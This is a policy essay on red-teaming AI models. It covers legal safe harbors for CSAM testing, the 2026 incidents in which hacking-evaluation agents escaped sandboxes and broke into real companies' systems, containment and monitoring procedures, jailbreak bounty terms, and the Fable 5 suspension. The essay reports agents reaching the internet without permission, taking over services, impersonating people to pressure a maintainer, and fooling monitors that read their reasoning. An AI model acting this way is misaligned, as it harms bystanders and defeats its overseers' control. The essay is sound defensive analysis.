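The question came up repeatedly in Parliament. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) answered a question about whether developers should have to follow the child-safety practices that the AI Security Institute and Thorn, an American nonprofit, recommended in December 2025. Narayan answered a second question, about mandatory testing of generative models, later in the same month as the first. The Act passed in April still left testing voluntary.

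The government could impose duties by another route. The Act lets ministers extend Britain's online safety law to AI services, including its rules on assessing the risk of illegal content and its financial penalties. They must report their progress to Parliament by the end of 2026 unless they have published draft regulations by then. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a separate proposal from October would give the government a general power, not specific to child safety, to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

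Campaigners are right that voluntary testing mostly covers companies that already care about child safety. A careless developer has little reason to pay for an authorisation, hire specialists and create a record of its failures. But requiring tests would make no sense before authorisations exist, because companies could comply only by risking prosecution. Each additional test may also produce more abuse material and expose more people to it.

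A narrower duty would avoid some of this. It could require developers of image and video generators to show results from an authorised tester before release, without running the tests themselves. A few specialist teams would then handle all the material, and small companies wouldn't have to build their own secure facilities.

### The American position

The United States has no general exemption for testers. Federal law prohibits producing, distributing or possessing CSAM, and its definition includes computer-generated images that look just like photographs of a real child. A narrow defence to a possession charge covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them.

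That defence suits somebody who finds an image by accident, but a test suite would quickly exceed its limit. Suppose a tester sends 200 prompts to an image generator whose safeguards fail 2% of the time. She should expect four illegal images, and the chance of getting at least three is about 76%. The defence also doesn't apply to a charge of producing the images.

Constitutional limits make the law less certain, but in a way that doesn't protect testers. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show children, and Congress replaced it the next year with narrower rules. Courts are still working out how far those rules apply to wholly invented children. A tester can't rely on this uncertainty, because she doesn't know beforehand whether the model will produce an invented face or one that resembles a real child in its training data.

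A good purpose offers little legal protection either. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Larry Matthews, a radio journalist who had sent and received abuse images and said he was researching a story.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, wants Congress to create a safe harbor for developers who test in good faith whether their models can produce CSAM. She argues that fear of prosecution keeps companies from attacking their own models as thoroughly as criminals will. She made the case in January 2026, after users of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of women and some children into sexualized images, which it posted publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.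 Not all sexualized images are illegal, so these figures are not counts of CSAM.

The Grok episode offers only limited support for a safe harbor, because xAI could have discovered much of the problem lawfully by asking Grok to undress a consenting adult in a photograph. Pfefferkorn's argument is more persuasive for companies whose models refuse such requests. They can find the remaining weaknesses only by trying harder to get past the refusals, which might produce illegal material.

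OpenAI also supports a safe harbor. It wants to avoid prosecution, but the public also benefits if its tests are thorough. A 2025 bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim addresses a related problem by encouraging developers to screen training data for known CSAM. Someone testing whether a finished model can produce new CSAM would need broader protection. A state could exempt testers from its own law, but federal prosecutors could still charge them.

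### Whether a defence would protect the wrong people

One objection to any such defence is that an abuser could use it. People caught with abuse images sometimes claim they were doing research, and a job as an authorised tester would give an offender access to such images and an excuse for having them.

The British approach deals with false excuses better than a general good-faith defence would, because a court can check whether a test was authorised beforehand more easily than it can work out afterwards what somebody was thinking. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed for AI research in general would be a poor model for tests that may produce CSAM, because it relies on judging conduct after the fact. Congress could adopt Pfefferkorn's proposal and still require testers to register in advance.

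Prior approval is less effective against an offender inside an approved organisation. The authorisation should therefore name the people it covers, and the organisation should vet them, stop anyone from working alone and prevent them from copying files. An abuser could still get through, but police forces and the Internet Watch Foundation already face the same problem when they employ people to look at child sexual abuse material.

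Careless companies are a more likely danger. In its memorandum, the government anticipated that an authorised tester might substantially fail to meet its safety conditions, and proposed a possible new offence punishable by at most a fine. For a large developer, a fine alone could cost less than proper security. The regulations should therefore state that a tester who breaks a serious condition also loses the defence and becomes liable for the original crime. They should make an exception for trivial breaches, so that an honest tester doesn't lose the defence for filing a form late.

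A company might also cite its authorisation as proof that its product is safe. The defence would cover only crimes committed during testing, so victims could still sue over harm caused by the released product. A regulator could discourage such safety claims by requiring companies that advertise their authorisation to publish their failure rates.

### Testing without creating the material

Until they have legal protection, developers can test the component abilities separately. They check whether a model can depict children in ordinary scenes, then whether it can produce sexual images of adults, but never ask for the two together. A model that can't produce sexual images at all is unlikely to produce sexual images of children. For the same reason, Thorn advises developers to keep pictures of children and adult sexual content apart in training data.

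The results are reassuring only if the model lacks one of the abilities. If it has both, the developer learns that the model could probably combine them, but not whether its safeguards would stop it. Component testing therefore measures capability and can't replace a refusal-bypass test.

A developer can learn more by disconnecting the image generator and sending the prompts to the input filter alone, so that no image is created. If the filter blocks 285 of 300 harmful prompts, the developer knows that the other 15 would have reached the model. The test doesn't show whether the model would have refused those 15 or whether an output filter would have caught the results. Outsiders can't run this test because only the developer can disconnect the generator.

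Testers can also try the same attacks on requests that the model is supposed to refuse but that involve fictional adults. If an attack works, the developer can strengthen the safeguard without testing that attack on a request involving a child. But developers often add extra protections for children, and tests involving fictional adults wouldn't show whether those protections work.

An outsider who sends real child-exploitation prompts to a live product takes a legal risk, even if she hopes it will refuse. The product might comply, and a prosecutor could regard even a refused request as an attempted crime. She should get legal advice before sending anything.

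### The people who see the results

Legal permission would let more people do work that can harm them. Staff who review abuse images can develop intrusive memories, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Testers have the added burden of inventing the requests themselves, and may spend hours thinking as an offender would.

The simplest way to protect reviewers is to show them fewer images. Suppose a test produces 1,000 images and an automated classifier flags 30. Reviewers could look at those 30 and a random 50 of the rest, for a total of 80. If all 50 turned out to be harmless, up to about 6% of the unflagged images, or nearly 60, could still be illegal. Checking 200 instead of 50 would lower that limit to about 1.5%, but reviewers would have to look at 150 more images. A team should decide in advance how much precision it needs and review only enough images to reach it.

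Reviewers can look at a small, blurred or black-and-white version of a picture first and enlarge it only if they can't otherwise grade it. They should be volunteers who can leave at any time without hurting their careers, and they should have limited daily hours and a counsellor who understands this kind of material. Contractors need the same support as employees, because developers often hire outside firms for the most unpleasant work. The British government included researchers' wellbeing in its expert group's remit, so it could make these measures conditions of authorisation.

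### Whether the British model suits weapons tests

Some supporters of confinement might like a similar system for chemical, biological and cyber tests, with only government-authorised testers allowed, but a legal defence would give weapons testers little that they don't already have. The British defence is valuable because the child-safety test would otherwise be a crime, whereas asking a chatbot about a pathogen is usually legal.

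There are exceptions. British terrorism law makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include a detailed answer about a weapon. Export controls may apply to technical answers that cross a border, and a cyber tester who attacks somebody else's computer can be prosecuted even if an AI wrote the code. A specific legal defence might reassure testers in these cases, but it would cover only a small part of their work.

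A government would have to make unauthorised weapons tests illegal to give authorisation the same force that it has for CSAM. That would probably do more harm than good, because it would stop independent researchers who report jailbreaks to developers but not someone who wanted to build a weapon. The CSAM ban also has a justification that a ban on weapons tests would lack, since an abuse image can harm a child even if nobody acts on it.

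A year after the British government announced the legal defence, there was still no sign of an authorised tester. The delay interrupted little existing work, because child-safety testing was already legally blocked. A similar delay in biology or cybersecurity would interrupt tests that developers rely on now.

The authorisation procedure could still be useful. A government could approve named testers, set conditions and withdraw approval from anyone who breaks them. For weapons tests, the natural thing to offer in return, instead of immunity from prosecution, is access to material that a tester can't lawfully get alone, such as an unguarded model or a confidential set of reference answers. People without approval could go on testing public products from ordinary accounts.

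## Running the tests without causing harm

Anyone who gives approved testers an unguarded model is trusting them to contain it. In the summer of 2026, two leading developers, a well-funded contractor and a government institute all found that AI agents had acted against real people or organizations during their tests. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

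In most of these tests, the testers deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure how well a model could hack. None involved trying to get past a refusal with a prompt. They are still the best evidence on whether institutions can run dangerous tests safely.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some agents got out of their sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and looked online for the answers to the test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

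Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. When they sent the credentials to Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21.

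OpenAI's August technical report describes earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, tightened its controls and resumed hacking evaluations on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

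OpenAI says that by July 23 it had shut down all work with the models involved and locked away their parameters. Six days later, it found another version still running.

METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, reviewed the incident independently. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, so the account of the earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI itself. That account is probably reliable, since the company had no reason to invent its own mistakes.

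### A fault that four developers shared

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems. In one, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

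All three happened in test environments run by Irregular, an Israeli security company. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Short deadlines may therefore harm bystanders as well as the quality of results.

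OpenAI, Meta and Google also had incidents in Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular notified all four developers in late July but that they disclosed the incidents separately, with Google last, in September. On August 7, Irregular was still declining to say whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

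The companies' accounts don't fully agree. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which a fictional target's name matched a real website. Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. A critic quoted by The Record objected that a shared cause doesn't turn several break-ins into one. The open connection could explain all three of Anthropic's cases, but the matching name explains only one.

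Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. In August, while its staff were gathering transcripts for METR to review, they found some runs they had overlooked, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In September it also revised its original explanation, which was that the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that the models' reasoning was biased towards dismissing evidence that the internet was real.

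### A government institute and later cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on so that its agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

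Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

The behaviour began on July 25. A general security alert revealed it on July 28, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. It found no resulting harm and worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reported on AISI's follow-up study in October. Mythos 5 kept attacking even after testers told it that its targets were real people unconnected with the exercise.

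More cases came out in the autumn. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists a false tip about an unsolved murder that a Claude model sent to a Philadelphia police website. It also lists failed attempts to hack a Canadian government site. Transluce considered these attempts consistent with OpenAI's agents but could not confidently link them to those agents. IT Pro reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of lost control.

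One October case is closer to a bypass test because the model's built-in safeguards were on. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, told agents never to give up looking for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organization behind the benchmark, on October 20, and some impersonated its staff. Epoch AI noticed the traffic, and its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on November 2, nearly two weeks after the first incident, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. By then, every testing company had had three months of warnings. *Niewinny asystent?* also says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI has not verified.

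### Why the rates can't be compared

Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about one in 47,000, while AISI's ten bad runs in 122 come to about one in 12. The nearly 4,000-fold difference doesn't measure how careful each organisation was, because they counted different things. Anthropic counted successful break-ins across many evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action, including failed ones, in a single exercise where every agent had internet access.

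Anthropic's figure also depends on whether incidents or runs are counted. Its three incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same company, so one run in 23,500 went wrong. Irregular gives a third figure, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but doesn't say how many it ran.

Anthropic's second search found one more incident, bringing the total to four in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. That rate looks about 2,500 times safer than the original figure, even though the number of known incidents rose, because the denominator is so much larger. A more useful rate would cover only runs with an open connection and would count attempts separately from break-ins.

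### Which lessons apply to bypass tests

Most bypass tests involve a chatbot that only returns text. It can't attack anyone during the test, so a tester with an ordinary account doesn't need a hardened sandbox. The main danger is that a harmful answer leaks later, perhaps through a shared folder or an email.

The containment lessons apply fully when testers try to jailbreak an agent, because the test is meant to defeat the safeguards that would otherwise help prevent harm. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its first three incidents, and OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's normal setup. If the jailbreak works on an agent that can browse and run code, the tester has an unguarded agent, possibly with an open internet connection and instructions to attack something.

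Records, notification and the handling of outputs matter in both kinds of test, and the procedure below applies to both. A team testing a plain chatbot can skip the parts about sandboxes.

### Before the run

The team should by default block all internet access except the connection to the model, and check from inside the sandbox that the block works just before each run. A contract promising isolation is not enough, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that internet access was open.

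After the incidents, Anthropic wrote rules for outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks them to first have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and with no internet connection. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs all gave agents at least some tasks that were impossible or appeared to be.

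The rules also tell testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model it has no access. If the model does have access, the false claim could lead it to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

Irregular plans to recheck its fictional company names before every run, because somebody may register a matching web address at any time. Addresses ending in ".test" avoid the problem, since nobody can register them, but they may reveal to the model that the target is fictional.

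Some hacking tests may be unrealistic without internet access, as both Lahav and AISI argue. AISI now requires staff to justify that access each time and is building finer controls on where agents can connect.

The team should then record how it set up the run. A commentary in SC Media recommends a dated record with these details:

- the version of the test environment;
- the network rules actually in force;
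- the permitted targets;
- the model and the state of its safeguards;
- whether other customers shared the environment;
- where the team has stored the evidence.

For a bypass test, the team should add the versions of the seed prompts, attacks and grader.

A testing team should write down what will make it stop a run. For an agent, this includes any unexpected outside connection and contact with any person or system not on the target list. For a chatbot, it might be the first answer that an expert considers usable for a weapon, because more like it would add danger but teach the team little. A team that needs a failure rate can continue if the grader records each score without keeping the answer.

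Written stop conditions would have helped OpenAI on June 27, when its staff had an alert and a correct explanation for it but let the run continue. Someone outside the testing team should also have to approve a restart. OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its services.

### During the run

A person or program has to monitor the test while it runs. Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Suppose it had read a random 1% of the 141,006 transcripts and recognized every incident it saw. With six bad runs in the full set, it would have had about a 6% chance of catching even one. Reading 10% would have raised that chance to 47%.

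Irregular points out that monitoring is difficult because an agent in a hacking test looks suspicious even when it is doing what the tester wants. But a test can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 goes wrong, and a monitor stops every bad run along with 1% of the harmless ones. It would stop about 100 harmless runs for each bad one. A testing team can check those runs and repeat them, whereas a hospital couldn't accept that many false alarms from software guarding its network.

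The monitor should check network traffic and actions as well as the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents, the ones that read the reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled them. AISI caught its incident by detecting unusual data leaving its network.

### After the run

If a test may have harmed someone, the team should tell that person or organization first. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday, July 24, and contacted the victims on Monday. A weekend is a long time for a company not to know that an intruder has its credentials. The team should decide before testing who will make the call, and shouldn't delay the call to work out why the incident happened. Early public statements should describe what the agent did without trying to explain it, since Anthropic had to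 revise its first explanation within six weeks.

Contractors must also tell their customers when a test environment is faulty. The SC Media commentary recommends that contracts require them to notify every customer whose runs used the environment, even if the fault was found in another customer's test. A customer could also ask the contractor to identify which of the customer's old runs were affected.

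Good records make that recheck quick, because the team can look up every run that used the faulty setup. Anthropic instead used an AI agent to search only the runs it believed could have reached the internet, so it missed the January incident. It found the runs it had missed only because it was preparing material for an outside reviewer.

The team should also wipe the environment between runs. At OpenAI, agents in a later run found secret keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain control of a system. At AISI, later agents found and used accounts that another agent had created.

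Immediately deleting all hazardous outputs, such as a chatbot's instructions for a weapon, would be safest for the public but would leave nothing to check. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later, and could not have done so if it had erased its transcripts after 90 days.

The team can resolve most of this conflict by keeping different things for different lengths of time:

| Material | What to do with it |
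|---|---|
| Run records and network logs | Keep for several years, after removing any passwords or keys |
| Ordinary transcripts | Encrypt and keep for at least a year |
| Usable details about chemical or biological weapons | Keep offline, with two people needed to open the file, and delete once an auditor has checked the grade |
| Working exploits | Keep offline until the developer has fixed the flaw and tested the fix, then delete |
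| Illegal images | Follow the conditions of the legal permission, and don't run the test without one |

How long the team keeps answers is a matter of judgement. When it deletes an answer, it can keep the grade and a hash of the text to check later whether a leaked copy came from its files. Deletion also has to cover backups and any copies held by an outside grading service or the company that hosts the model.

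### Whether institutions are the safe place

Opponents of confinement can fairly say that approved status did not prevent any of this. OpenAI, Irregular and AISI would probably have scored well on legal responsibility and expertise, two common criteria for approval, yet each made a basic mistake. AISI concedes that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Confinement can also spread mistakes, as when four developers relied on the same contractor and one fault affected all four.

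Institutions can also overlook faults in their safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, says that Anthropic had not noticed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. If the gap affected public products, outsiders running ordinary bypass tests might have found it sooner.

Supporters of confinement can reply that only institutions had the means to investigate. A hobbyist could not have searched 481 million transcripts or secured a model's parameters. Courts, legislatures and outside reviewers such as METR can also hold institutions accountable for what happened. METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI from the inside.

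Both arguments are partly right, but logs help less than the second implies. Hugging Face and Epoch AI noticed the attacks on them without help from the testers, and a project maintainer rejected the malicious code in AISI's test. AISI did catch its own incident and reported it within about a week. Anthropic had logs going back months but did not search them until OpenAI's announcement.

Being accountable also doesn't guarantee that a company will answer questions. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not released its logs or said whether anybody had been reviewing network traffic. A week later Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, and it agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks.

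The incidents can't show whether independent testers would have done better, because those testers seldom get unguarded versions of the leading models and nobody has searched their records for similar failures. The incidents do support restricting unguarded agents to testers who can contain them and reconstruct what they did. They give very little reason to stop people from sending prompts to a public chatbot.

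An approver can check for this ability instead of relying on an applicant's reputation. It could pick one network setting from the past year and give the applicant until the end of the next day to list every run that used it. An applicant who would need weeks isn't ready to hold an unguarded agent.

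## Reporting a bypass that works

A tester who gets past a model's safeguards has information that the developer needs and that a criminal could misuse. Someone then has to receive the report, repeat the jailbreak, judge how serious it is, fix the weakness, check the fix and warn other developers whose models may have the same problem. Who does each of these jobs, and whether anyone does, depends on the company and the type of harm.

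### Where a tester can send a finding

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological threats. Researchers apply, and those Anthropic accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. They get a set of harmful biology questions and free use of the latest model with its filters on, so they can attack it without risking their own accounts. They can submit reports all year. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are.

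Participants may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed, or to discuss the questions, the filters or the models. Anthropic may indefinitely keep and publish what participants submit.

OpenAI runs a similar bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They describe Anthropic's program as covering the same four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic's terms mention only biological threats. A tester with a purely chemical jailbreak should ask Anthropic whether its bounty covers it.

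Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 very differently. Since mid-2026, anyone has been able to report one without signing an NDA. People who report one can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google says such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and points users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could not describe a method of attack, got no acknowledgement and had no way to follow up. SpaceXAI gives an email address. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step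 guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

| | OpenAI's weapons bounty | Anthropic's biology bounty | Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber program | Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a jailbreak? | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone | Nobody, except through general feedback or email |
| Does the tester sign an NDA? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
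| Does the developer pay? | Yes | Up to $35,000 | No | No |
| Can the tester publish? | Only with consent | Only with consent | Yes, at an agreed time | No agreed terms |
| Can the tester warn other developers? | Unclear without consent | Unclear without consent | Yes | No agreed terms |

Google's reason for having no program is weak, because a developer needs to know about jailbreaks, even the ones that take a long time to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples.

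A tester should read a reporting channel's terms before submitting anything, because they can determine what she may do with the finding. If a jailbreak works on models from three companies and she submits it to one company's bounty program, she may need that company's consent to warn the other two. She should get that consent in writing before submitting. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws, encourages researchers to report separately to every affected AI company, so she could reasonably ask to do the same with a jailbreak.

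### What the secrecy protects

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A criminal could use a jailbreak that a researcher published before the developer fixed it. Anthropic's biology questions list what the company especially wants its models not to answer, and details of the filters would help people trying to get past them. Paid programs also give testers an alternative to selling jailbreaks on the black market, a danger Anthropic has raised.

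None of these reasons fully explains why a researcher can't say, a year after the fix, that she found a universal jailbreak and that the company took four months to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that NDAs forbidding this protect the developer's reputation more than they protect the public. They want NDAs to cover harmful answers and full prompts but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They also want exceptions that let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

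Publishing a general description seems about right for biological jailbreaks, because it leaves out the dangerous parts but tells the public how often safeguards fail. The description could still help attackers if it named a kind of attack that continued to work on an open-weight model. An independent reader could check the description before publication, which would be safer than giving the developer a permanent veto.

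Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure, not because the risk is lower. Anthropic announced the cyber program on the day the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, which supports their view. Another explanation is that defenders can use the details of a cyberattack to protect their systems, whereas hardly anyone can use a model's answer about a pathogen to protect themselves. A company could reasonably be more open about cyberattacks than about pathogens and still be too secretive about pathogens.

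They also suggest that some developers ignore reports for fear of lawsuits. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI later withdrew its support. But OpenAI is one of the two companies that do accept jailbreak reports. The explanation may be correct for the companies that don't, but OpenAI's testimony isn't evidence about them.

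There is little evidence on how many good testers the NDAs drive away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote critical comments on a web forum about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, including one from a person who was interested but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization about its own problems. Developers could help answer this question by publishing how many applicants they accept and how many of those decline to sign.

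### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the release by moving staff from other teams. It had also set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

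Researchers at Amazon found a way around those filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order under export-control law to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

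The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software could lose service even if all their staff were American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every internal tool that might be sending requests to either model.

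The government and Anthropic gave different accounts. CNAS reports that officials had heard of researchers at Amazon and several other companies finding jailbreaks that apparently yielded information useful for cyberattacks. The administration considered its source highly credible. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. These accounts do not make clear how much chance Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak before the department acted.

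The government had reason to worry. Fable 5 contains the same model as Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that removed enough of its safeguards would give the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. On June 12, officials could not be sure how many of the safeguards Amazon's technique could remove, and Anthropic, which was telling them not to worry, had a financial interest in selling the model.

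Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It said no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

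Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's researchers had only gained access to routine defensive work that the filters blocked as a precaution.

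This comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report added little risk. It is weaker evidence that the technique itself adds little risk, because the technique might have found other flaws that the weaker models would miss. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and didn't report how many tries the other models needed. In its first statement, on June 12, Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, previously known flaws. It left out the exploit code, which it mentioned in its June 30 account.

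Amazon's finding may not have been the most serious one. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's launch documents, that the UK AI Security Institute had extended its jailbreak of Fable 5 from single exchanges to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The government's order nevertheless followed the Amazon report, and the two findings were hard to compare without a common scale.

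On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

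A filter that blocks 99% of attempts can still let a persistent user through. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and account monitoring might catch someone who keeps trying. A tester checking a fix should still try the jailbreak many times and in several variations.

The new filter also sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could produce the same results. If Anthropic's comparison was right, users could still get those results. The fix made sense as a way to restore Fable's margin of safety and satisfy the government, but it probably did little to stop cyberattacks.

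### Acting before anyone has scored the finding

The order was a poor match for the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners, but the order as written covered only foreigners. In practice it also took Mythos 5 away from trusted partners using it for defence, although the reported problem was with Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department used the legal power it had, which was designed to control who receives a technology rather than to get a flaw fixed.

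CNAS describes several responses milder than cutting off public access. A government could first have the developer patch the jailbreak, correct the safeguards more broadly or limit access to people with verified identities. It could also help likely victims strengthen their systems. In June the government took the most drastic step, cutting off public access, within three days of the model's release.

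Suspending a model can still be justified before anyone knows how serious a jailbreak is. Like delaying publication, it's reversible, and it can be worthwhile if someone uses the time to investigate. The investigation requires a named team, a deadline and a list of tests. The first test would check whether weaker public models give the same results. Anthropic says it had already begun this comparison on the day of the order. CAISI could have repeated it independently and published a provisional score within days.

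Unscored reports are also easy to misuse. Amazon develops models that compete with Anthropic's. There is no sign that its researchers exaggerated, but a less honest rival might if an alarming report could take a competitor's product off the market. A developer could also dismiss a serious report as minor. An independent score would make both kinds of misuse harder.

### Two ways to score a jailbreak

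In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels. A finding at CJS-0 is merely informational, and the levels from CJS-1 to CJS-4 stand for low, medium, high and critical severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores:

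- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

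If capability gain is zero, the grader rates the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever its other features. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the grader may raise, for example if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon or if combining it with another flaw makes it worse.

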